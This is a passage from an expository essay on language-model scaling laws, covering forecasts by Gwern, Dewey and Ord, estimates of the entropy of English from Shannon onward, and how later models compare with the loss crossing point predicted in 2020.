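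The pronoun example shows that an important error can add little to the loss, but not that most errors of this kind are important. Obscure names, the layout of old web pages and the odd habits of individual writers are also rare, and a model may use its capacity on these instead of on reasoning. Gwern had similar doubts. A model might absorb more and more literal facts without learning to think, or reasoning might need more text than exists to stand out from the noise. Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that neither problem was fatal, because the model could learn a new task from a few examples in its input without further training. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted this ability from the loss, or who could say what a further 30% reduction in the loss would bring.

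### The distance to human prediction

Gwern also used the compute law from the GPT-3 runs to estimate how far GPT-3 was from human performance. The law gives a loss of about 1.73 nats per token for GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days. Gwern compared this with 3.3 for GPT-2 and wrote that the loss had halved, but the 3.3 is in bits. It equals 2.30 nats, so the loss had fallen by only 25%.

This correction helps the argument that small reductions in loss matter, since the striking gain in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from a smaller drop than Gwern thought. Gwern expected a thousand times more compute to lower the loss to 1.24 nats. After the correction, this 28% reduction would be slightly larger than the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3, rather than much smaller.

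Gwern's forecast assumed that the compute law would hold for another two or three orders of magnitude "before crossing over and hitting harder diminishing returns", which puts the crossover between 364,000 and 3.6 million PF-days. The published crossing is at 10,000 PF-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Only the 2020 joint fit puts it as late as 3 million PF-days. If the data law became the limit instead, and each run read its text once, the lowest loss at 3.6 million PF-days would be about 1.44 nats, a reduction about 60% as large as the one Gwern forecast.

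Gwern had few measurements for comparing GPT-3 with people. Most were in perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On one collection of news sentences, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43, and an extrapolated figure for people was 12. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 1.92 after seeing examples, while OpenAI had put people between 1 and 2 without giving a source. From such figures Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which would put human loss at 0.86 nats per token. Under the compute law, reaching that loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern estimated that this would cost around $10 trillion in 2020, falling to $1 billion by 2038 if the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months.

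Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible, and the result depends heavily on what "twice the error" means. If it means twice the perplexity instead of twice the loss, the human loss is 1.04 nats. Under the compute law, a model would reach that loss with about 45,000 times GPT-3's compute, a fiftieth of Gwern's figure.

The two figures for human prediction also differ. At the 2020 ratio of 4.3 characters per token, 0.86 nats per token is 0.29 bits per character, well under half of the 0.7 bits that Gwern gave. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats is 0.58 bits per character, so by Gwern's figure it already predicted text better than people. The measurements come from different texts and aren't directly comparable, but GPT-3 clearly reasoned less well than people. Either 0.7 bits is too high for web text, or a model can match human prediction without human ability. A loss of 0.86 nats would also be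 about half the floor in the 2022 formula. If that floor were the entropy of the same text, neither people nor models could reach 0.86.

### A forecast that avoids the compute law

Daniel Dewey also extrapolated far beyond the crossing in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which uses order-of-magnitude calculations to consider whether models could match human capabilities. He estimated that the largest training runs of the next 20 to 50 years could use 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ operations, on budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion. That is about 10⁸ to 10¹⁴ PF-days, at least 10,000 times the compute at the published crossing.

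Dewey used the 2020 joint fit of model size and data instead of the compute law because he judged the fit more likely to hold for very large models, citing OpenAI's two discussions of the contradiction. The joint fit avoids the contradiction because it already includes the limit set by text. He derived the best split of compute directly from the fit. With the 2020 constants, the loss then falls as C^−0.044, where C is the compute, instead of C^−0.050. As a check, he calculated that a model trained with GPT-3's compute should have 127 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

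Dewey then asked how large a network would have to be to match a human brain on any task that takes a person a second or less. He used estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At about 10 operations per parameter, that corresponds to a network with 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. He assumed that the brain performs as well as a network of that size trained until it stops improving. Compute-efficient training stops earlier, so the network has to be 2 to 2.25 times larger to reach the same loss. He treated the result, about 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters, as an upper bound, since most tasks probably use a small part of the brain. Matching the brain would take between 10¹² and 10²⁶ data points.

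A floor in the loss would not change this comparison, because adding a constant to the joint fit raises the loss of both networks equally and leaves the ratio of their sizes the same. Dewey's estimate therefore doesn't depend on the loss falling towards zero, but it does assume that the rest of the formula holds far outside the range of the experiments and that equal loss on a task means equal ability at it. The second assumption is safer for Dewey than for Gwern, since Dewey meant the loss on the task itself, not the loss on web text. However, each task then needs its own plentiful training data. Dewey added in 2022 that he had not taken Chinchilla into account or checked how it would change his figures.

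### The cost of each reduction

The philosopher Toby Ord argued against being impressed by scaling in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss. With an exponent of 0.050, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so each halving of the loss takes about a million times the compute. Under the other 2020 laws, the data needed grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers had already increased compute by that much for one halving, and that by a third it would probably be "game over".

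Ord acknowledged that the models had improved. Compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each step brought a clear gain. By the compute law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, according to the Epoch AI estimates he used, but in his view they shift the curve without changing how steeply the required compute rises.

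Ord thought the 2022 results made the returns to compute look worse, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on a log-log plot. The compute needed would then grow faster than any fixed power of the accuracy. But the bend may only reflect a floor, and near a floor the total loss is a poor target. No model could halve a loss of 2.0 nats if the floor were 1.69. The reducible loss in the 2022 formula falls as C^−0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute, and a millionfold increase in compute cuts it to roughly an eighth. How poor the returns look therefore depends on whether the loss is measured from zero or from the entropy of the text.

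Even when the loss is measured from the entropy, each further reduction is expensive, and whether it is worth the money depends on what the model can do afterwards. Ord, though he opposed this view, wrote that the real-world effects of AI might grow much faster than the technical measures of quality, and that this could justify the spending.

He was more sceptical when OpenAI published graphs of its compute and revenue, both roughly tripling each year. In a forum exchange in February 2026, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he pointed out that if compute caused the revenue, the exponent linking them would have to be almost exactly 1. He thought it more likely that rising revenue was paying for the compute. He also said that adding processors to the first stage of training, on raw text, could stop bringing useful new abilities even if the scaling laws held, and he was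 neutral on whether they would.

### What the loss leaves out

Average loss can also hide differences between models. Yizhou Liu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) that a low loss is necessary for good performance but may not be sufficient. A wide network and a deep one might reach the same loss, with the wide one better at recalling facts and the deep one better at reasoning. This conjecture seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, where loss predicted performance regardless of network size. But those networks shared a design and learned from the same mixture of problems, so the experiments couldn't have shown such a difference.

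The mixture of training text also matters. The average loss counts every token equally, and a crawl of the web contains far more gossip and advertising than mathematical proofs. Learning to imitate forum posts can therefore lower a model's average loss much more than learning to prove theorems. A laboratory that wants a model to prove theorems may do better to add mathematical text than to seek a lower loss on the whole web. Losses on the old and new mixtures are then not comparable.

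Liu's own theory predicts that the loss keeps falling toward its floor without reaching it at any finite scale. The theory includes three sources of error, which shrink as the network gets wider and deeper and trains for longer. When a laboratory divides its compute well among width, depth and training length, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), close to the 2022 exponent, so halving it takes 64 times the compute.

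Nevertheless, Liu proposes stopping training on raw text well before the loss reaches its floor. He compares writing to a chaotic system, in which a small error at each step grows until the text goes far astray. The length of text that a model must write coherently therefore determines how low its loss must be. Once it can write long enough coherent passages, it can learn to check and correct its own work, and later training with examples or rewards can teach it to reason. Liu suggests that a critical value of the loss marks this point, but he doesn't estimate that value or report an experiment.

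If he is right, the last bits may still carry what Gwern thought they did, but a laboratory would have a cheaper way to teach reasoning than by predicting ever more text. In the same forum exchange, Ord cautioned that this method, training with rewards, works only for abilities whose results a developer can verify, and that the industry trains heavily on only some of these. Progress on benchmarks has therefore become a less reliable guide to how good models are at everything else.

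## How much entropy English text has

Arguments about the last bits of loss assume that models are approaching a floor. The breakdown point predicted in 2020 put that floor at about 0.57 bits per character, but OpenAI's loss curves for text were too straight to confirm or refute this estimate. Other evidence comes from prediction experiments, which began in 1951 with people as the predictors.

### Shannon's guessing game

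In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon reduced English to 27 symbols, the capital letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or 4.76 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowered this to 4.03 bits, frequencies of letter pairs to 3.32 and frequencies of triples to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences and wanted to include the effect of whole phrases and sentences, so he used a human subject. Anyone who speaks English already knows a great deal about which letters follow which.

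In the experiment, a subject guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage and keeps guessing until the guess is right. The experimenter writes down the number of guesses, and the subject moves on to the next letter with all the text so far in view. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and on the second 8 times, and needed more than five guesses only 8 times.

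The list of guess counts holds all the information in the passage, because an identical twin who made the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the text from it. Given the list 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, the twin would take the first guess three times, the fifth guess once and then the first guess again. The passage and the list therefore have the same entropy, and the list is easier to analyse because most of its entries are 1.

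Let qᵢ be the share of letters that the subject finds on guess i. For a subject who always guesses in the best order, Shannon proved that

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

An example from his paper shows why the shares give a range instead of a single value. Suppose the subject finds 60% of letters on the first guess, 20% on the second, 5% each on the third and fourth, and 2.5% each on the fifth to the eighth. These shares could come from a text in which the best guess for every letter has a 60% chance of being right, the next a 20% chance, and so on. The uncertainty is then 1.87 bits per letter, the upper bound. The same shares could also come from a text in which 40% of the letters are certain, 30% are an even choice between two, 10% among four and 20% among eight. The average uncertainty is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.1 bits per letter, the lower bound.

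Shannon took his samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that the only subject was Shannon's wife, who made 1,600 predictions, 100 at each of 16 context lengths.

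Sampling error is easy to see in the results. As the known letters increased from 7 to 11, the upper bound rose from 1.8 bits to 2.3, although more context can't make an ideal predictor's task harder. The lower bound also holds only for an ideal predictor, and Debowski (2018) notes that human guess counts can replace an ideal predictor's only if people guess in close to the best order. The subject also guessed some passages backwards, which should in theory be equally hard, and got 66 first guesses right, compared with 70 forwards. From rough calculations, Shannon thought the true entropy was far enough above the lower bound to make up for human mistakes, so he was fairly confident in both bounds apart from sampling error.

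Mahoney narrowed the range in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* by having a compression program play Shannon's guessing game. The program gives every letter a probability, so its actual loss can be compared with the bounds calculated from its guesses. On Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character and the loss was 2.06, 62.5% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the loss was 66% of the way up. A similar position between Shannon's bounds would be about 1.05 bits per character. The program modelled letters but not words, and its loss moved closer to the lower bound as it processed more of Hardy's text, so the position for a fluent reader may be lower.

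### Betting on the next letter

The gap between Shannon's bounds would remain even with an unlimited number of guesses, because a guess count doesn't record how confident the subject was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked people to bet instead. The subject divides some starting capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the symbol that comes next pays 27 times its value and the other stakes are lost, so putting a fraction b of the capital on the right symbol multiplies the capital by 27b.

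After n symbols, with a starting capital of 1 and a final capital of S, the entropy estimate is

log₂ 27 − (log₂ S) / n

This equals the average of −log₂ b over the text, which is the cross-entropy loss in bits with a person's bets in place of a model's probabilities. Someone who spreads the money evenly across the symbols ends with the starting capital and scores 4.76 bits. At 1.3 bits per character, the capital grows about elevenfold with each symbol. Over a long text, a subject who knew the true probabilities and bet in proportion to them would score the entropy, and anyone else would score higher.

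Ren and colleagues report that twelve people bet on passages of up to 75 characters from the Jefferson biography and scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits, while two people bet on 220 characters of a psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. People reading the same passages scored differently, so each score partly measures the reader's skill. Later papers summarise the results slightly differently. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (Guerrero, 2009) gives 1.25 to 1.35 bits, and *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives 1.25 for the text that Shannon used.

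### The game with 683 players

Other researchers repeated the guessing game with one to eight subjects, and most of their upper bounds were about 1.6 bits or higher. One group found no improvement beyond 32 letters of context. Ren and colleagues suspected that these experiments were too small. They recruited 683 subjects in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people for short online tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions. The text was 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging 151 characters and reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols.

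They also wanted to repeat the betting method, but most subjects gave up because they had to set 27 stakes for every letter. In the guessing game, the share of correct first guesses rose from below 20% with no context to nearly 80% with about 100 letters, close to the result for Shannon's wife. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.41 bits, at about 70 letters of context. They extrapolated the upper bound to unlimited context and got 1.22 bits, which they report as the entropy.

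The researchers couldn't stop subjects from looking up the sentences online, and didn't know how well each one spoke English. Each subject could make only as many guesses as the sentence had letters, so poor guessers tended to drop out before the end. This would have lowered the entropy estimates for long contexts, which came only from the remaining subjects. More than 85% of the subjects were still guessing at 70 letters, and the researchers discarded all data beyond that point.

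Their main criticism of Shannon's experiment is that it was too small. They estimate that a stable result may need as many as 1,000 predictions for each length of context, whereas Shannon had 100, and that using fewer may make the entropy look too low. A small sample misses many of the rare letters that take ten or twenty guesses, so the guess counts look more regular than they are.

### Why counting underestimates and coding overestimates

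Han, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space*, prove that this bias affects any estimate based on observed frequencies. Even for the simplest kind of text, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, plain counting needs many more observations than the square of the number of symbols. Google's One Billion Words collection has about two million distinct words, so even predicting each word from a single previous word would take well over 4 × 10¹² words of text. The best possible method reduces the requirement only by a logarithmic factor.

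Guerrero counted sequences of letters in 21 classic novels with 20.3 million characters in all. In *Don Quixote*, the estimated uncertainty of the next character falls from 4.39 bits with no context to 0.13 with nine characters of context, and to −0.03 with eleven, though uncertainty cannot be negative. By that length, most sequences occur only once in the book, so each one seems to determine the next character completely. To get his final estimate of 1.58 bits per character, Guerrero found the block length at which the estimated uncertainty reaches zero and divided the entropy of blocks of that length by the length. The estimate therefore depends on how much text he had, and ranges from 1.50 to 1.78 for individual novels.

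Coding instead gives an upper bound on the entropy, which is more useful for testing a proposed floor. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses a predictor's probabilities to compress text into a file, with almost exactly −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. Anyone with the same predictor can recover the text from the file. The average code length is therefore the predictor's loss in bits, and the bound holds whether the predictor is a person, a table of word frequencies or a neural network.

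### From trigrams to large language models

In 1992 a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, reached 1.75 bits per character on the 5.96 million characters of the Brown Corpus, after training on 583 million words. Teahan and Cleary got 1.46 bits with a compression program in 1996. By 2019 the lowest published upper bound from a neural network was 1.08 bits, according to Ren and colleagues. They objected that such figures reflect improvements in the models and provide little information about the language, so they returned to human subjects. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, cite 0.99 bits for the best neural models on a collection of Wikipedia articles and expected academic English to have even lower entropy.

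Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *LLMZip*, combined arithmetic coding with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. They compressed a million tokens of text8, a cleaned extract from Wikipedia with only lower-case letters and spaces. LLaMA's loss was 0.7093 bits per character, and the compressed text took 0.7101, so the coding added almost nothing. The best conventional compression program they found in the literature had reached 1.2 bits per character on the full text8 file.

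The comparison with conventional compression programs favours LLaMA. A conventional program starts with almost no information about a file and learns its statistics while compressing it. LLaMA had already learned English from a huge amount of other text, and the size of the compressed file doesn't include LLaMA's parameters. This is an advantage for estimating the entropy of English, which depends on how well a predictor can do once it has learned the language.

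In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. The loss was 2.56 nats per token, or about 0.92 bits per character at four characters per token. This is higher than LLaMA-7B's figure for Wikipedia text, although Llama-3.3-70B has ten times as many parameters. Fiction is harder to predict than an encyclopedia, and the stories were short, from about 100 to 2,500 tokens.

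Zhong and colleagues also estimated the entropy without predicting words. They split a text at random points into at most K chunks, then split each chunk the same way until only single tokens remained. This produces a random tree, and the entropy of the possible trees grows in proportion to the length of the text. For K = 4, the entropy is about 2.5 nats per token. When they had language models split the Reddit stories into meaningful chunks, the chunk sizes matched the random trees best at K = 4. Children's stories matched a smaller K and modern poems a larger one, and the models' losses on the three kinds of text rose in the same order.

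If real trees were as random as the model assumes, this result would imply a lower limit on the entropy of fiction, because a fixed way of splitting a text gives it only one tree. But matching chunk sizes doesn't show that real trees are that random, since meaningful trees could have the same range of sizes and still be much more predictable. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the organisation of meaning accounts for a large part of the entropy, and they say their method ignores word choice and grammar.

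### Text the model has already seen

A code length is an upper bound on the entropy only if the text is new to the model, since a model can encode a memorised page in almost no bits. LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia articles, so Valmeekam and colleagues considered their text8 result of 0.71 bits per character optimistic. They repeated the test on *Legends of Texas*, a book that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had released in May 2023, and got 0.84. LLaMA may still have seen parts of the book, since it was first published in 1924 and parts could already have been online.

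The 0.13-bit difference may also come from the type of text. Even within text8, the loss ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 bits across ten batches of 100,000 tokens each. That is a large range for an estimate used to predict where the compute law must fail.

Entropy estimates also depend on which characters are counted. Shannon pointed out that spaces between words are almost completely redundant in long texts. Counting them as characters therefore lowers the entropy per character by 18%, so 1.0 bit per character with spaces equals 1.22 bits per letter without them. Most of the early experiments used 27 symbols, while Guerrero's novels used 78 on average, including capitals and punctuation. The 2020 figure of 0.57 is also for ordinary web text with capitals, punctuation and numbers. Valmeekam and colleagues thought that testing LLaMA on lower-case letters alone might have put it at a disadvantage,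 because it had learned from ordinary text.

### Ten thousand characters of context

Shannon's subject saw at most about 100 letters, but language models can use far longer contexts. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (January 2026), the Princeton physicists Colin Scheibner, Lindsay Smith and William Bialek measured code length at every distance from the start of a passage, up to about 10,000 characters. They used OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with about the same number, Qwen3 with 8 billion, and their own model with 1.7 billion. Their nine text collections included web pages from C4, English Wikipedia, BBC news, long narratives and two sets of poems.

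On the web pages, all four models had code lengths within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. The models differed considerably at shorter contexts, but the three from large organisations agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Their code lengths were still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Code lengths for Wikipedia articles declined similarly. Poems had much longer codes and seemed to reach a plateau, but Scheibner and colleagues tested them over only half as many tokens and had far fewer passages of poetry than of web text.

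As contexts grew longer, the models could predict a growing share of tokens almost perfectly, which accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. A general shift towards more predictable tokens accounted for the rest. When the researchers trained their own model, its code length at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its code length at long contexts kept falling. This fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues that more training text lets a model use links over longer distances.

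Memorisation could also make the code length decline with context. A model that has seen a web page in training may need several hundred words to recognise it, after which its predictions become very accurate. This is a risk here because the researchers trained their own model on a filtered subset of C4. The BBC articles carry dates, so the researchers could choose text newer than a model's training data, and they report that the code length declined with context in all their collections.

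Long-range links in text can also be measured without a model, using the mutual information between characters a given distance apart, which is how much knowing one character helps in guessing the other. In C4, it fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and then very slowly, roughly as distance to the power −0.12, over at least a hundredfold range of distances. The links extended over thousands of characters. In Wikipedia they were weaker and seemed to fall off faster beyond about 1,000 characters. At long distances the mutual information was small but well above the level expected by chance.

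These measurements show that text has long-range structure, but not how much a perfect predictor could gain from it. The researchers consider two explanations. Distant words may affect each other directly, as when a character's name returns after several pages, or every word may depend on something shared by the whole text, such as its topic or style, which a model identifies more precisely as it reads. They argue that if the second explanation is right, the texts without a plateau must have less than half a bit of entropy per character once the topic is fully known.

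### Hilberg's conjecture

If the code length never levels off, the entropy rate could be zero. Hilberg proposed this in 1990. Shannon had read his own results as levelling off at around 100 letters, but Hilberg argued that they also fit a decline in entropy per character in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the length of the context. The total entropy of a text would then grow as √N, so a text four times as long would contain only twice as much information.

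Results from large language models don't support a decline as fast as 1/√N. Starting from Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter at 100 letters, that rule gives 0.27 bits at about 2,300 characters. LLaMA-7B, with a context of that length, used 0.71 bits per character on text8. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't disprove the conjecture. But Scheibner and colleagues also found a much slower decline than short contexts would suggest. They still consider the code lengths consistent with an entropy rate of zero.

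The results for different contexts in *LLMZip* suggest how slow such a decline would be:

| Context (tokens) | Wikipedia text (bits per character) | *Legends of Texas* (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.914 | 1.092 |
| 127 | 0.751 | 0.897 |
| 255 | 0.724 | 0.862 |
| 511 | 0.709 | 0.842 |

Under Hilberg's rule, each doubling of the context would lower the entropy by 29%. The last doubling in the table lowered the loss by only about 2% in both texts. If the loss kept falling by 2% with each doubling, halving it would take a context about ten billion times longer. The gains also shrink as the context grows, and the last one was a little over half the size of the one before. If this pattern continued, the loss would level off at about 0.69 bits for the Wikipedia text and 0.82 for the book.

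Henighan and colleagues faced the same choice between the two extrapolations when they tried to find a floor in the loss on text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* includes a floor in its fits for C4, while Scheibner and colleagues see no plateau in the same dataset. Their web curves come only from documents with at least 4,096 tokens, which may contain more long-range structure than typical web pages.

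If Hilberg's conjecture is true, the irreducible loss in a scaling law would depend on the length of the text window the model reads. The loss would still be above zero, because the window is limited, but a laboratory could keep lowering it by using longer windows, and no single number would be the entropy of English.

Hilberg's conjecture makes most sense for a single connected text, such as a novel. In a collection of unrelated documents, each document brings a new subject and new facts, so the uncertainty can't keep falling from one document to the next. The documents in WebText2, the collection used for the 2020 fits, averaged only about 1,100 tokens, so the collection's entropy rate must be above zero even if the conjecture is true of books.

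### The estimates side by side

The table compares the 2020 figure with the other estimates, in bits per character.

| Source | Text | Bits per character | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, crossing point | Web pages | 0.57 | Conjecture from two fitted laws |
| Shannon | Biography | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower and upper bounds at 100 letters |
| Shannon's bounds with Mahoney's correction | Biography | about 1.05 | Calculated |
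| Cover and King | Biography and psychology book | 1.25 to 1.35 | Upper bound from bets |
| Ren and colleagues, measured | Newspaper sentences | 1.41 | Upper bound at 70 letters |
| Ren and colleagues, extrapolated | Newspaper sentences | 1.22 | Upper bound at unlimited context |
| Trigram model, 1992 | Brown Corpus | 1.75 | Upper bound |
| Teahan and Cleary | English text | 1.46 | Upper bound from compression |
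| Guerrero | 21 novels | 1.58 | Counting |
| Best neural network by 2019 | English text | 1.08 | Upper bound |
| Arora and Zhang | Wikipedia | 0.99 | Upper bound |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Wikipedia extract | 0.71 | Upper bound, text probably seen |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | *Legends of Texas* | 0.84 | Upper bound |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | about 0.92 | Upper bound |
| *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* | Web pages | 0.71 to 0.84 | Extrapolated to unlimited context |
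| Scheibner and colleagues | Web pages | no final value | Still falling at 10,000 characters |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Recent web text | 0.38 to 0.48 | Assumed before fitting |

Every figure is above 0.57 except the floors that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed. This doesn't confirm the 2020 estimate, because most of the figures are upper bounds and would be just as compatible with an entropy of 0.3 bits. The only lower bound is Shannon's 0.6, just above 0.57. But Shannon's bound comes from 100 predictions by one person and applies to 100 letters of context. Entropy can be lower with longer contexts, so it isn't a lower bound for a model that reads thousands of characters.

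The human results can't set a lower bound on the entropy of English either, because a person guessing letters in an experiment is a poor substitute for a perfect predictor. People score 1.2 to 1.4 bits in most of these experiments, well above what models reach on other texts, though some of the difference may come from the text, the alphabet and the models' much longer contexts.

OpenAI's own fits pose a more direct problem for the conjecture. The compute law based on the GPT-3 runs puts GPT-3's loss at about 0.58 bits per character on text similar to WebText2. If the entropy of that text were 0.57, GPT-3 would have predicted it almost as well as any model could in 2020. A similar problem would arise for the 2022 formula's constant of 1.69 nats per token, or roughly 0.6 bits per character, if it applied to the same text.

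### What an average over 1,024 tokens can measure

Even a perfect model's loss in the 2020 fits would have been above the entropy rate, because the model would have almost no context for the first tokens in each 1,024-token window and couldn't use text from before the window to predict the last ones.

The LLaMA results give a rough size for the first effect. In a 512-token window, the first 32 positions have at most 31 tokens before them, the next 96 have at most 127, and the next 128 have at most 255. The losses on the Wikipedia text imply an average over the whole window of at least 0.734 bits per character, which is at least 3% above the 0.709 at the end. The excess would be smaller in a 1,024-token window, where the early positions make up a smaller share.

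How much the text before the window would lower the loss depends on which extrapolation is right. If the gains from longer contexts keep shrinking as they did for LLaMA, all the context beyond 511 tokens would lower the loss by only about 3% more. If the loss keeps falling without a plateau, the gain has no fixed limit, although WebText2 documents would usually end before it became large.

A nearly perfect model's average loss over 1,024 tokens could therefore come within several per cent of the entropy rate of WebText2. Even a 3% error in the floor, however, would change the compute at which the law must fail by a factor of almost two. The average also couldn't measure the entropy of English as a whole, because WebText2 is one collection of web pages and estimates of the floor differ widely between kinds of text.

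The narrower quantity is the right one for predicting where the compute law has to bend. The law describes the loss on those web pages in windows of that length, and that loss can't fall below the entropy of the same pages in the same windows.

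## What happened when models passed the predicted point

If a model at the crossing had already learned almost everything it could from text, the loss of every larger model should have stayed close to 1.7 nats per token. Laboratories have since trained models with hundreds of times the compute of the published crossing, but few published a loss, and almost none measured it on web text like that of 2020. Progress could also have stalled while the loss kept falling, if laboratories had run short of text or models had stopped gaining ability.

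### How far past the crossing models have gone

The published crossing of 10,000 PF-days equals 8.64 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 (OpenAI, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,650 PF-days. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same figure, 87,000 petaflop-hours, or 3,625 PF-days. GPT-3's training therefore used a little over a third of the compute at the published crossing.

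OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, but Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 23 times the predicted point. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above 10²⁶ operations, or at least 115 times the predicted point, was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That total includes both text prediction, the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning, a later stage that xAI's launch presentation suggested took about as much compute as the first.

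The table compares GPT-3, GPT-4, Grok 4 and three other models with the crossing. Its last two columns are calculated from two extrapolations, which predict the loss for a compute-efficient run of each size. One uses the power law from the GPT-3 runs, and the other uses the 2022 DeepMind formula, which has a floor of 1.69 nats. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) rewrites that formula, for the best split of compute, as C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5, where C is compute in operations and L is the loss.

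| Model | Year | Operations | Multiple of the crossing | Loss by the power law | Loss by the 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.36 | 1.73 | 1.95 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 5.76 × 10²³ | 0.67 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.92 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 23 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
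| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 580 | 1.22 | 1.77 |

At GPT-4's compute the two predictions differ by 0.4 nats, which is more than a change of tokenizer is likely to explain. GPT-4's loss on ordinary web pages would show which was closer, but OpenAI has not published it.

A training run large enough to reach the crossing predicted in 2020 is now small. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how much computation the largest data center could do in a month. At that rate, the whole site would need less than two hours to perform as many operations as the crossing requires.

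The crossing was also predicted to come at a trillion parameters, but that figure is now hard to compare with real models. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many alternative blocks. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses only 13 billion for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations counting the active parameters, or 4.1 × 10²⁵ if one wrongly counts them all. By active parameters, Trinity Large is much smaller than the network at the crossing, but its training used more compute and 17 times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, the same compute would have trained a network of about 1.5 trillion parameters on only about 150 billion tokens.

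### Losses close to the crossing

The GPT-3 team saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law after extending it by two orders of magnitude. The law implies a loss of 0.58 bits per character for GPT-3, almost at the crossing's 0.57, but tests on other text suggest that the loss was somewhat higher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, lists 0.624 bits per byte for GPT-3 on OpenWebText2, a public collection of pages linked from Reddit. Even that figure may understate GPT-3's loss on unfamiliar text, because its training included nearly three passes through OpenAI's similar collection.

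Gopher did worse, at 0.677, despite using more compute. DeepMind plotted loss against model size and found a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher, with 280 billion, "noticeably deviates" from the line on many test collections, though not on a collection of old books. The team suggested that Gopher had trained too little or that the power law was failing at this scale.

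Later evidence favours the explanation that Gopher had trained on too little text, though its results could have been taken as the first sign of the breakdown predicted in 2020. Chinchilla, a smaller DeepMind model trained on more text with the same compute, soon beat Gopher on every text collection reported. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives the best model size for Gopher's compute budget as 40 billion parameters by the 2022 formula, or 70 billion by a refit to the web collection C4. Gopher was four to seven times larger than that.

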